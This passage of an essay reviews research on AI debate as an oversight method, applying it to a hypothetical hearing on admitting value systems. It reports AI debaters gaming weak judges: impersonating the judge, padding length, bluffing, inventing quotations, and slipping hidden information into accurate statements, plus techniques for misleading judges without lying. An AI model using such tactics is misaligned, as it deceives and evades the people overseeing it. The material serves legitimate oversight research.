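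A debate about System P might also end with whether P's victims can feel pain, which nobody can test, whereas the dispute over primes ends with a number that anyone can check. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) makes a similar point about a debate over which of two immigration policies does more good, where a compelling lie may beat the correct answer.

Irving and colleagues have their own doubts about using debate for moral questions, because people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and some good arguments rely on concepts the judge cannot understand. They think judges above some level of competence can rely on debate, but they do not know whether people reach that level.

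### Misleading a rational judge without lying

Even a judge who reasons perfectly can do badly if one side decides what to investigate. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a judge who knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but must report the results in full. The judge would acquit everyone if there were no investigation, and would convict only the guilty 30% if the investigation were perfect.

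The prosecutor does better by designing a flawed investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three sevenths of innocent ones.

| Out of 100 defendants | Investigation points to guilt | Investigation points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent | 30 | 40 |

When the investigation points to guilt, the chance of guilt is exactly 50%, so the judge convicts. Of 100 defendants, she convicts 60, although she knows that only 30 of them are guilty. She also knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, but convicting is still a reasonable response to what she has learned. Her verdicts are right in 70 cases, which is no better than if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation.

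P's advocate could do the same without reporting anything false. It could commission tests that every harmless value system would pass, but many abhorrent ones would pass too.

If the defence lawyer can also order tests, she would ask for one that separates the 30 guilty defendants from the 30 innocent ones who look just like them, and convictions would fall from 60 to 30. More generally, when the judge is uncertain, the defence gains from a decisive test if she leans towards conviction, and the prosecution gains from one if she leans towards acquittal. So if a decisive test exists and both sides can order it, one of them will always do so while the judge is uncertain.

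So the model supports matched advocates, as long as someone can run the decisive test. For Q, a thorough study of the members' consent might come close to being decisive. But if no possible study can show whether P's victims would suffer, P's advocate might bring the adjudicator to 50% with honest but weak research, and the opposing advocate would have no stronger study to commission.

### When both sides have the same facts

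In many disputes, everybody has the same facts and the advocates argue about what those facts mean. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) studies persuaders who cannot change or hide the facts but can offer interpretations of them. It assumes that the listener accepts whichever interpretation makes the known facts most likely, given what she believed beforehand.

In their main example, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and her next three succeeded. An investor wants to know the chance, θ, that the sixth will succeed, and she starts out considering every value of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. In truth, θ has been the same for every company, and if she assumes this, her estimate is 57%. A persuader who wants her to invest says that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. If she accepts this, her estimate is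 80%.

The investor compares the two stories by working out how probable the actual record is under each. If θ never changed, the probability is the average of (1 − θ)²θ³ over all values of θ, which is 1/60, or 1.7%. If θ changed after the second company, she averages over θ separately for each period and multiplies the results, which gives 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, or 8.3%. She believes the false story, that θ changed, because it fits five times better. It fits well because the persuader saw the record before choosing where to put the break.

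In the model, adding an opponent with the opposite aim leaves the investor at 50%, where she was before she knew anything about the entrepreneur, rather than bringing her back to 57%, as one might expect. The interpretation that fits best is one on which this exact record was bound to happen, because that gives the record a probability of 1. The investor then learns nothing about the entrepreneur's ability, since the record would have been the same whatever that ability was. Any interpretation that moves her away from 50% fits less well, so the other persuader can always beat it. Schwartzstein and Sunderam conclude that competition between opposed persuaders tends to neutralise the data.

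A contest between equally skilled advocates could be worse for a hearing than an advocate who lies. Suppose disgust leads an adjudicator to start out thinking that two value systems, P and Q, each have a 10% chance of deserving admission. In each hearing, the two advocates explain away each other's evidence, so she still gives each system a 10% chance afterward. Neither advocate has misled her about any fact, but she has learned nothing that would help her judge whether one system deserves admission more than the other.

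The full result holds only if the listener will consider every interpretation. Some facts have only one plausible interpretation, and competition between advocates does not weaken their effect. Evidence that Q's members consent might have only one, while evidence about whether they remain the same people afterwards might be open to almost any. The adjudicator would then give their consent full weight and ignore the question of identity, even if identity mattered more.

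An advocate who sticks to the true interpretation is at a disadvantage. If the investor will consider any interpretation, a persuader can raise her estimate to 99% against an opponent who argues only for the true one. The persuader can raise it only to 76% against an opponent who also wants her to believe 57% but will use a false story that fits the data better. Like paltering, such a story can comply with a rule that advocates use only accurate claims.

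Schwartzstein and Sunderam's listeners never think of their own interpretations, and they do not discount a story because somebody made it up after seeing the facts. A trained adjudicator could do both. However, Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main results hold when listeners are more sceptical of biased persuaders.

### Errors that neither side can find

The debate over prime numbers worked because Bob always knew which half of Alice's answer was wrong, but in some debates he would not. Suppose Alice says that a very large number has no factors, when it is the product of two large primes. She splits the range of possible factors into intervals and says that each contains none. A quick test shows Bob that the number is not prime, so he knows that at least one of her claims is false. To find out which, he would have to factor the number, and no known method can do that in a reasonable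 time for numbers of this size. Whichever interval he challenges will almost certainly contain no factors.

A dishonest debater can break an easy question into hard ones, so that both sides know there is a mistake but neither can find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem and credits it to 2020 work by Elizabeth Barnes, where it arose unintentionally.

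Suppose P's advocate presents a 1,000-step argument that the victims feel nothing, and one step is wrong. The opposing advocate has time to check 50 steps chosen at random, so it has a 5% chance of finding the error. Usually the adjudicator sees 50 sound steps and an opponent who insists there is a mistake somewhere. A valid argument of the same length for Q would look the same to her if the opponent made the same complaint. The advocates are equally good in both hearings, and making them better might only make the arguments longer.

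The opponent could demand that P's advocate write out the argument in steps simple enough for a person to check. But as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, that version can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning was short.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of debate. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into a few subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's figure is too high or too low, and then breaks that subclaim down. After several rounds they reach a question small enough for a person to answer. Alice earns points only if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and larger errors earn her more. Later rounds are worth more points.

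Bob no longer has to find the mistake. Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither of them can tell which. Bob says that the argument as a whole certainly fails and that each subclaim has a 10% chance of being the false one. Alice picks one, which is probably true, so his figure is off by only ten percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, his figure will be off by at most one point, so she earns almost nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, on average over many questions, Bob can do this against any dishonest prover without using much more computing power than the prover does.

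But Bob can also cast a little doubt on every step of a valid argument. An honest Alice can therefore be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts add up to only a small doubt about the whole. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong.

ρ is 10 for a chain of ten steps that must all hold. If each step has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chain may be certain to fail, as Alice's did. Suppose instead that two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and the conclusion depends only on what the majority found. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that ρ is then 4, so if each study has a 10% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 40% chance of being wrong.

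The method rejects unstable arguments even when they are honest, because it cannot distinguish them from dishonest ones. This is the safe choice if Alice is arguing for System P. But if the only good case for System Q is a long chain of reasoning about personal identity, the method rejects Q as well. So it reduces wrongful admissions partly by allowing more wrongful exclusions. Making the advocate for exclusion the prover would reverse these risks.

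The proof has other conditions that a hearing might not meet. An honest Alice must know the right answer to every subclaim she might have to defend, and Bob must be about as capable as Alice. Alice can offer only a few subclaims at a time, because the proven limit on Bob's work rises steeply with their number (about 65,000-fold from five to ten subclaims). The first version of the main theorem also had an error in its definition of stability, which three of the researchers found and corrected.

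The proof treats the person's answer to the final small question as correct, and this is the most important condition for a hearing. If that question is whether a process would turn a member of System Q into something monstrous, the adjudicator's disgust determines what counts as the right answer. The method can build a large conclusion from her small judgments without being able to improve those judgments.

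Even a correct verdict would not guarantee that the advocates had behaved well. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can usually win honestly in many ways, and can choose one that also serves another purpose. In their model, a debater slips extra information into its statements while remaining accurate enough to win. Each round reveals only a little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. For example, Q's advocate might deserve to win but argue mostly with true stories about how often disgust has misled people, and the adjudicator might then be more willing to admit System P a month later.

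### An illustration of what matching can do

A simple formula using log-odds shows how these effects might combine. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, and adding 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The formula and all the numbers below are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured any of them.

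log-odds of admission = prior + perceived merits + (advocate for − advocate against) + format advantage

The prior is the adjudicator's view before the hearing, and the perceived merits are the part of the case's real strength that she recognizes. The term in brackets is the advocate-advocate gap. The format advantage is any help one side gets from the hearing itself, regardless of the merits, for example because its arguments are easier to make than to check. Suppose she starts at 10%, which is −2.2 in log-odds, and the perceived merits are −1 for System P and +1 for System Q.

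| Set-up | Chance of admitting P | Chance of admitting Q |
|---|---|---|
| Matched advocates, no format advantage | 4% | 23% |
| Advocate for admission leads by 3 | 45% | 86% |
| Matched advocates, format advantage of 2 for admission | 23% | 69% |
| Matched advocates, adjudicator cannot see the merits | 10% | 10% |

For P, the sum in the first row is −2.2 − 1 = −3.2, which gives about a 4% chance that the adjudicator admits it. If P's advocate leads by 3, the sum rises to −0.2, and the adjudicator is almost as likely to admit P as to exclude it. Matching the advocates brings the chance back down to 4%, so on these numbers it is well worth doing.

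The advocates in the third row are equally matched, but P's chance is 23%, nearly six times as high as in the first. The format advantage doesn't depend on which advocate is better, so matching the advocates cannot remove it. It probably grows with the advocate-adjudicator gap. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, expect supervising an AI system to get harder as the system gets further ahead of its supervisor. Suppose the format advantage is half the advocate-adjudicator gap. If the advocates stay equally matched but both improve, and the gap goes from 0 to 2 and then to 4, P's chance goes from 4% to 10% and then to 23%.

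The advantage could also favour exclusion. If the adjudicator accepts any long argument in which nobody can point to a mistake, she helps whichever side relies on long arguments. If she rejects every argument she cannot follow to the end, she helps the other side. With a format advantage of 2 for exclusion, P's chance would fall below 1%, but Q's would fall from 23% to 4%.

P and Q differ only in their perceived merits, which depend on the adjudicator doing some checking herself. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that, in tests with AI judges, debate helped only if the judge treated a critic's statements as claims to verify and the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers. If the adjudicator cannot follow the merits at all, the perceived-merits term is zero for both systems. The hearing is then perfectly even-handed,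 and she admits each system one time in ten.

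## Do human judges decide better after watching AI systems debate?

A hearing can do better than chance only if the adjudicator can assess some of each case's merits for herself. Experiments on debate measure something close to this ability. Researchers choose questions with known answers, have two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, and count how often the judge is right. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an assigned answer that is wrong about half the time.

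The early results depended heavily on what the judges could see. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that one or two turns of argument did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues gave debaters a text that the judges could not read, and debate beat consultancy. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also hid the text from the judges but used AI debaters. Debate helped again, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, and human judges did better than AI judges. Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on tasks such as mathematics and coding. They found that when no information was hidden from the judges, debate did not reliably beat letting them answer alone. Elasky and colleagues suggest that some of the earlier gains came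 from debaters retrieving evidence for the judge, which is easier than helping the judge verify an argument.

A hearing would involve both tasks, because Q's advocate could describe life in communities the adjudicator has never visited, and the argument that P's victims feel nothing would need checking.

### Correcting people about unfamiliar science

The best current evidence on human judges comes from Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), who also tested whether AI debaters argue better for their own beliefs. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate developments in science and technology that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and 3D-printed organs. The debaters were matched at least in being the same model.

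Each judge first chose between two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. The judge then chose between two narrower statements, in this example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it funded exploratory research and gave up. After reading a debate with three turns per side and about 100 words per turn, the judge chose again. The rules forbade looking anything up.

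The study analysed 507 people across five experiments, but the main result comes from 92 people who each read one debate and 80 who each questioned one consultant.

| Judges | Number | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, all | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, began with the true general view | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, began with the false general view | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
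| Consultancy, all | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Consultancy, began with the true general view | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy, began with the false general view | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |

The overall gain from debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale but did not make them more accurate.

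The numbers of judges who changed their minds are more revealing than the averages. Of the 38 judges who were right before the debate, only 4 (11%) switched to the wrong answer. Of the 54 who were wrong, 19 (35%) switched to the right one. So debate corrected wrong answers more often than it overturned right ones. After consultancy, 44% of the judges who had been right and 41% of those who had been wrong switched, as one would expect if many simply followed the consultant.

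Suppose these rates carried over to a hearing, which is a large assumption, and that disgust made every adjudicator start out against both System P and System Q. After a debate, 11% would wrongly admit P and 65% would still wrongly exclude Q. These error rates add up to about 76%, compared with 100% for adjudicators who cannot tell P from Q. After consultancy, they would add up to slightly more than 100%.

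That is real progress, but about four in ten judges (39 of 92) still ended with the wrong answer, and 35 of those had been wrong from the start. Judges who began with the false general view were right less than half the time after the debate.

The samples are also small. The debate group happened to start well below the consultancy group and finished only about 9 percentage points above it, a gap that could easily be chance with so few people. Another 89 judges read a debate and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time. This might mean the correction spread to related beliefs, but the result is not clearly different from guessing.

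The false side may have had an unusually hard job. Carro and colleagues required each debater to stay consistent with the matching general statement, so that the two would not drift towards the same position. A debater defending the false account of American policy therefore had to maintain that nobody had built a reliable supersonic airliner, while its opponent could cite Concorde. An advocate for System P could choose a more defensible position, and its opponent might not have such a clear counterexample.

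### Voting and talking it over

A panel could combine its members' views by voting or by discussing the case first. Carro and colleagues studied both. For voting, they took 216 people who had already judged debates in three of the experiments and sorted them into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, without having them meet.

Before the debate, a majority vote would have given the right answer in 43.1% of groups, and afterwards in 62.5%. When the researchers weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, so that one very sure judge could outvote two doubtful ones, the figure rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. This was the best result in the human experiments, but it was better than the simple majority's result by just two groups out of 72.

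Confident judges were somewhat more likely to be right. Among people who were at least 85% sure after a debate, 75% were right, compared with 61% of everyone in that analysis.

Simple arithmetic accounts for most of the gain from voting. If three judges are each right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). In the three experiments that supplied the groups, about 59% of people were right after the debate. At that rate, the formula gives 63%, almost exactly the accuracy the researchers found for majority voting.

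By the same formula, voting does harm if each judge is right only 44% of the time, because the majority is then right only 41% of the time. Larger panels do even worse, because the majority becomes more likely to repeat an error that most members share. In the groups where most members began with the false general view, even the weighted vote was right only 44% of the time, compared with 86% in the other groups. If most people on a panel find System Q repellent and a debate corrects only a minority of them, a vote is more likely to exclude Q than a single adjudicator is.

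Discussing a debate made people more confident but did not clearly make them more accurate. In one experiment, 127 people met in online chat rooms after reading a debate and talked for 3 to 10 minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another, 105 people discussed the case with two AI systems, one on each side. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a gain that could be due to chance, and their confidence rose by 5 points. A panel can therefore become more certain through discussion without becoming more accurate. A few minutes of typed chat is a poor substitute for a jury's deliberations, though, so longer discussion might do better.

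Panels of AI judges suggest one reason. In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong answer 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models with different assigned backgrounds, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong answer 27.8% of the time. The copies seem to have followed the majority whether or not it was right. Human panellists differ more than copies of one model do, but people chosen from one profession or culture might feel the same disgust.

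### When both sides have the same evidence

The science debates gave judges new facts. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether presentation alone can change verdicts.

They used four detective stories with known solutions. One AI debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect, chosen because many earlier readers had thought them guilty. Both debaters had the whole story, and the rules forbade them to invent facts or bring in outside evidence. The 369 judges had not read the story. Each read one six-turn debate and named the culprit, with a $0.50 bonus for being right.

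In most of the debates, one side used one of four techniques:

| Technique | What the debater did | Shift towards that side (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Fixed attention on information introduced early | 9.2 |
| Fallacies | Used faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 |
| Jargon | Used technical or legal language that added nothing | 7.2 |
| Length | Wrote more and added a supporting reason | 11.1 |

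Taken together, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them, with a confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. A case that would otherwise have split the judges evenly would go about 59 to 41 in that side's favour. None of the four effects is statistically significant alone, and there is no evidence that they differ, so the table does not show which techniques work better.

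Liu and colleagues' selection of debates probably raises their estimate. They tried each manipulated debate on six AI models and kept it only if at least one model's verdict moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric that had already worked on an AI judge, and typical rhetoric would probably have a smaller effect. This selection is fairly realistic for a hearing, though, because an AI advocate could test versions of its speech on thousands of simulated adjudicators and deliver only the one that worked best.

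Requiring advocates to state only accurate facts would not prevent any of this, because the debaters already had to follow that rule. Letting both sides use the same techniques might help more. Only one side used a technique in each debate, and the effects might have cancelled out if both had, although the experiment did not test this. But the judge would then have had to find the evidence among twice as much jargon.

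Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order. However, each story used only one order, with that debater speaking first in two stories and second in the other two, so the second pair may have been harder to solve. If the two pairs had about equal numbers of judges, overall accuracy was only slightly better than chance.

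Few people noticed the manipulation. When asked after their verdict, 30% correctly identified the side that had used a technique, and 11% correctly named the technique. Those who identified the side had voted for it less often than the others had (48% compared with 63%). Noticing the technique may have protected them, or some may have found fault with a side because they had already rejected it.

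The judges who explained their verdicts by pointing to physical evidence, such as an object at the scene, were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for judges who gave other explanations. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that judges do better when a case gives them concrete evidence. In a hearing over System Q, records showing what the members agreed to might provide that evidence.

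### Judges with strong views

The people who judged the science debates mostly had weak opinions, whereas an adjudicator might loathe a value system before the debate starts. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) came closer to that situation in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who together judged 448 debates and 448 consultancies. The judges could question the debaters, which were two copies of GPT-4o with access to scientific sources. One of the claims debated was that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks.

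Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy under consultancy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. The gain from debate was about 7 points for both the mainstream group and the sceptics, so it was not limited to people whose general outlook was already sound. With a lone consultant, accuracy fell from 63.4% to 56.0% in the mainstream group but rose from 59.3% to 64.3% among the sceptics. Debate's lead over consultancy among sceptics was therefore under 5 points and could be due to chance.

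Judges' confidence mattered more than their outlook. Judges who were wrong but less than 40% sure changed to the right answer after debate 62% of the time, compared with 33% for those who were wrong and at least 70% sure. A confident adjudicator who is wrong about System Q would probably stay wrong. But confident judges who started with the right answer gave it up only 13% of the time, so a confident adjudicator who rightly rejects System P would usually keep her view.

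Giving an adjudicator time to investigate for herself may not help her catch an AI's errors. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language, over several weeks. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually right, and then did research online. The research made them more confident in the AI's answers even when those answers were wrong. Half of the participants also received a list of research questions from the AI to help them check its work, but overall this half did no better than the rest.

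These people heard only one side, so the result may not apply to a hearing in which an opponent points out what to look for. Recchia and colleagues tested a short form of debate in an earlier experiment with a much older model, GPT-3.5. People who read one argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, those who did not were right 69% of the time, and the model alone was right 75% of the time. The researchers say this is little evidence about longer debates. It does show that a protocol can look useful because people defer to a model that is usually right, which they cannot do when two equally capable models disagree.

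### Advocates that learn the judge's weaknesses

If adjudicators make mistakes at random, asking more of them will reveal the mistakes. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* distinguishes these random mistakes from systematic errors, where people tend to be wrong in the same direction. Systematic errors are more dangerous in a debate because an advocate can steer the argument towards them. Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata call this judge hacking. Carro and colleagues summarise their 2026 paper as saying that such errors could let a dishonest debater win, and that a diverse jury might reduce the risk.

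The experiments on human judges used general-purpose AI models that followed instructions and had not been trained to win debates. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when models are trained to win. One copy of a Google model, Alice, solved mathematics problems, and another, Bob, criticised her solutions. A weaker AI judge decided whether Alice's answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes that she won, and Bob's was the rest.

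When the researchers trained Alice alone, she learned to fool the judge. Late in training, nearly all her solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic, and her accuracy fell while her reward rose. With Bob in the game, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded her for answers that were actually correct. For a hearing, this is good evidence that an opponent can protect a weaker judge from an advocate that is learning to exploit that judge.

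But Bob, the opponent, learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials his criticisms grew longer and longer, and he won almost every time because the judge was biased towards long answers. The researchers solved this by limiting him to between 50 and 150 words, which also prevented him from explaining subtle errors fully. They think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restricts the players.

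Instructions may not be enough to control advocates, which is worrying. The researchers told Bob to confirm correct solutions and object only to serious flaws, but they rewarded him for defeating Alice. By the end of training, he argued just as aggressively as when they told him to attack. With a weaker judge, he bluffed, invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the question, and the judge often believed him. GPT-4o became much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories when researchers told it to use only accurate claims, but an advocate trained to win hearings might learn to ignore that rule.

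Bob also found it easier to recognize the truth than to convey it. He learned to classify Alice's answers accurately when Kenton and colleagues rewarded him for that, but improved only slowly when they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. They suspect the judge was too stubborn or too inconsistent for him to learn from. An advocate could likewise see exactly what is wrong with System P's case and still struggle to convince a human judge.

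### Wider gaps and weaker judges

Nobody can yet test people against advocates far more capable than today's AI systems, but researchers can pair AI judges with stronger AI debaters. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player 400 points ahead should win about 10 games out of 11. They then calculated how well oversight would work in a chain where a trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, and every check has to succeed.

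The chain would succeed 51.7% of the time across a gap of 400 points if it used debate for checking and had the best number of links. The success rates for three other tests of oversight, such as finding sabotage in code, were between 9% and 14%. All of these rates fall when the system at the top is stronger. The 51.7% is the success rate of a whole chain, so it does not mean that a judge 400 points behind would get half of her debates right.

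The individual debates gave a more hopeful result. More capable debaters were not noticeably better at defeating the judge, probably because a better liar also faced a better opponent. More capable judges, however, did decide better. If this held for people, matched advocates could keep improving without making the adjudicator's task much harder, whereas in the earlier illustration the format advantage grew with the gap between advocate and adjudicator. But these debates used AI judges and quiz-like questions, and Engels and colleagues note that some positions may be easier to argue whether or not they are true.

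Other experiments with AI judges are less encouraging. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance, and the accuracy of Gemma, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general view, it was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% afterwards, whereas people with false views improved. This comparison is imperfect because a model told to hold a view may only be acting as if it does.

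In the two pairings where Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from debate, the judges checked the proposed answer themselves much less often once a critic joined. An adjudicator who leaves the checking to the opposing advocate would make the same mistake, and one who delegates her judgment to a weaker but trusted AI system might rely on a judge that debate does not help.

### No answer key

These experiments could measure judges' accuracy because someone already knew the right answers. The researchers could look up whether a claim about masks was true, and the writer of a detective story had decided who committed the crime. There is no answer key for a verdict on a value system, so if 60% of adjudicators voted to admit System Q after a debate, an outsider would not know whether the 60% or the other 40% were right.

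Carro and colleagues left out disputes of this kind for that reason. They wanted topics on which people hold opinions, but the topics people feel most strongly about, such as divisive political ones, often have no agreed answer. An experiment on such a topic could show that a debate changed people's views without showing that it improved them. If people found a correct morality, they could check an adjudicator's decisions against it, but they would then have much less need for a hearing. If there is no correct morality, the best standard might be what the adjudicator would conclude after years of careful thought, but nobody could look that up.

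Some questions in a hearing have answers, such as whether Q's members signed consent forms, what they knew at the time and how many later complained. These questions are much like the claims about masks, and the experiments suggest that debate between matched advocates would modestly help an adjudicator answer them. The experiments give much less reason to think that debate would help with her final step, judging from the facts whether a way of life is abhorrent.

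Debate may well work worse on that step. Kenton and colleagues warn that subjective questions lack a "truth anchor", so an AI judge may find it much harder to distinguish persuasive arguments from sound ones. An honest advocate in a factual debate can point to something like Concorde, but a moral debate may ultimately depend on the adjudicator's own reaction. She has more relevant experience than the judges in the science experiment, because she has made moral judgments all her life and most people have never thought about 3D-printed organs. But that experience does not include minds created for punishment, or people who have remade themselves beyond recognition.

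Even when there is an answer key, a judge can reach the right answer for a bad reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most studies check whether a judge rejected a flawed solution, but few check whether she found the flaw. A judge who rejects a bad argument because it sounds arrogant is counted as correct, but judging by tone would not help her reject a bad argument from an advocate who sounded modest.

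One kind of test would still work without an answer key. Liu and colleagues measured how far verdicts moved towards the side that used a technique, without needing to know the culprit. Researchers could show adjudicators two versions of a moral debate that differed only in jargon, length or speaking order. If the verdicts differed, something other than the merits must have moved them. But an adjudicator who excluded every value system, or admitted every one, would also pass this test.

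## Could superhuman advocacy win admission for values that really are abhorrent?

An adjudicator who wrongly admitted System P might never find out, because no answer key would show her the mistake. The argument that a superhuman advocate could lead her into it runs as follows:

1. AI advocates can become far more persuasive than any human.
2. An advocate's power to persuade need not depend on whether its side is right.
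3. Moral claims have no check that is independent of the arguments about them.
4. Once a value system has its share, taking the share back is very hard.
5. So a hearing may admit an abhorrent value system, perhaps permanently.

The conclusion is only that superhuman advocacy may win admission for abhorrent values, which may also happen at a hearing with human lawyers. To show that wrongful admission is likely, the argument would have to account for the opposing advocate and show that an equally persuasive opponent could not reliably prevent it.

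### Is there a ceiling on persuasion?

AI systems already out-persuade human experts, but Hackenburg and colleagues measured a lead of only a few points, which disappeared when the AI had to write at human speed. The claim that AI will become far more persuasive than any human is therefore a forecast. One philosophy paper, *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* (2026), predicts that this will happen within our lifetimes.

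There may be a limit to how far AI can surpass humans at persuasion. A commenter on *Slightly super persuasion will do*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that persuading other people has probably helped humans to reproduce for a long time. Evolution may therefore have made us good at it, whereas there was no such selection pressure for mathematics, so AI would have less room to improve on us. The post also reports a friend's view that people, unlike software, notice a new trick and adapt. Politicians already take advice from specialists who know far more than they do and often exaggerate the dangers in their own field, without simply obeying them.

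These are good reasons to expect persuasion to improve more slowly than mathematics has. But people adapt to a trick when they find out that it has harmed them, and the harm from admitting System P would fall on minds in remote galaxies. Even a ceiling near the human level would not be very reassuring. The post cites Lenin and Napoleon as people who gained enormous power over others, although they also had armies, which an advocate in a hearing would not have.

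### Why persuasiveness and merit can come apart

GPT-4o was about as good at spreading belief in conspiracy theories as at reducing it. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026) similarly found that language models swayed both the people they debated and the audience, but could not show that they understood how good an argument was. People who suspected that they were dealing with an AI were more critical, which is mildly encouraging, since an adjudicator would know that the advocate was an AI.

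Training could make an AI more persuasive without making it more often right. *Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing proofs?* raises the concern that training AI to do better philosophy would make it better at persuading us of incorrect positions. The obvious method is to have professional philosophers grade an AI's arguments and to reward it for high grades. If the graders approve of 80% of its sound arguments and 80% of its subtly unsound ones, it earns the same reward for both and learns only to sound right. A friendly AI trained this way could recommend a terrible principle in good faith. Its developers could penalise it when it wins approval for answers they can prove wrong, but that would not help with questions where nobody can prove anything.

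Moral views have sometimes changed for reasons other than merit. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of polygamy, once a defining practice of the Mormon Church. After intense pressure from the US government, the Church's president announced in 1890 that he had received a revelation against it. The pressure changed what Mormons did and later what they believed, and most now disapprove of polygamy.

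If AI advocates become able to argue convincingly for almost anything, an adjudicator will learn less from being convinced. Suppose she gives a value system a 10% chance of deserving admission, and human lawyers can make a convincing case for 60% of the systems that deserve it and 5% of those that don't. If she then finds the case convincing, her estimate should rise to 57%. If AI advocates can make a convincing case for 95% of the deserving systems and 80% of the others, it should rise only to 12%.

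*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* calls this kind of effect undercutting defeat. An undercutting defeater removes the support for a belief without showing that the belief is false, as when someone learns that a red lamp is shining on a wall that looks red. The paper argues that persuasive but unreliable AI would undercut beliefs formed through argument in general. On these numbers, an adjudicator who had just heard a brilliant case for System P should be 12% sure of it, but she would probably feel much surer.

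### Can anyone check a moral claim?

Bentham's Bulldog accepts in *Can AI do philosophy?* that philosophical answers are mostly unverifiable, but argues that we can still know them. For example, we know that stars that have moved beyond the visible universe still exist, though we can't observe them. The essay gives about a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

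It describes two ways of getting there. People can recognise better philosophy than they can write, so human philosophers could grade AI systems that are slightly better at philosophy than they are, and those systems could grade the next generation. In the other proposal, from Carl Shulman, developers would build several AI systems that reason in different ways, find out which does best in fields where they can check the answers, such as mathematics and forecasting, and trust that system on questions where they can't.

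Both proposals are for AI systems that seek the truth, but an advocate argues for an assigned side. Grading might not even distinguish between the two sides, because graders would mark the quality of the reasoning and mostly ignore the conclusion. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the ideal Kantian might be no better or worse at philosophy than the ideal utilitarian.

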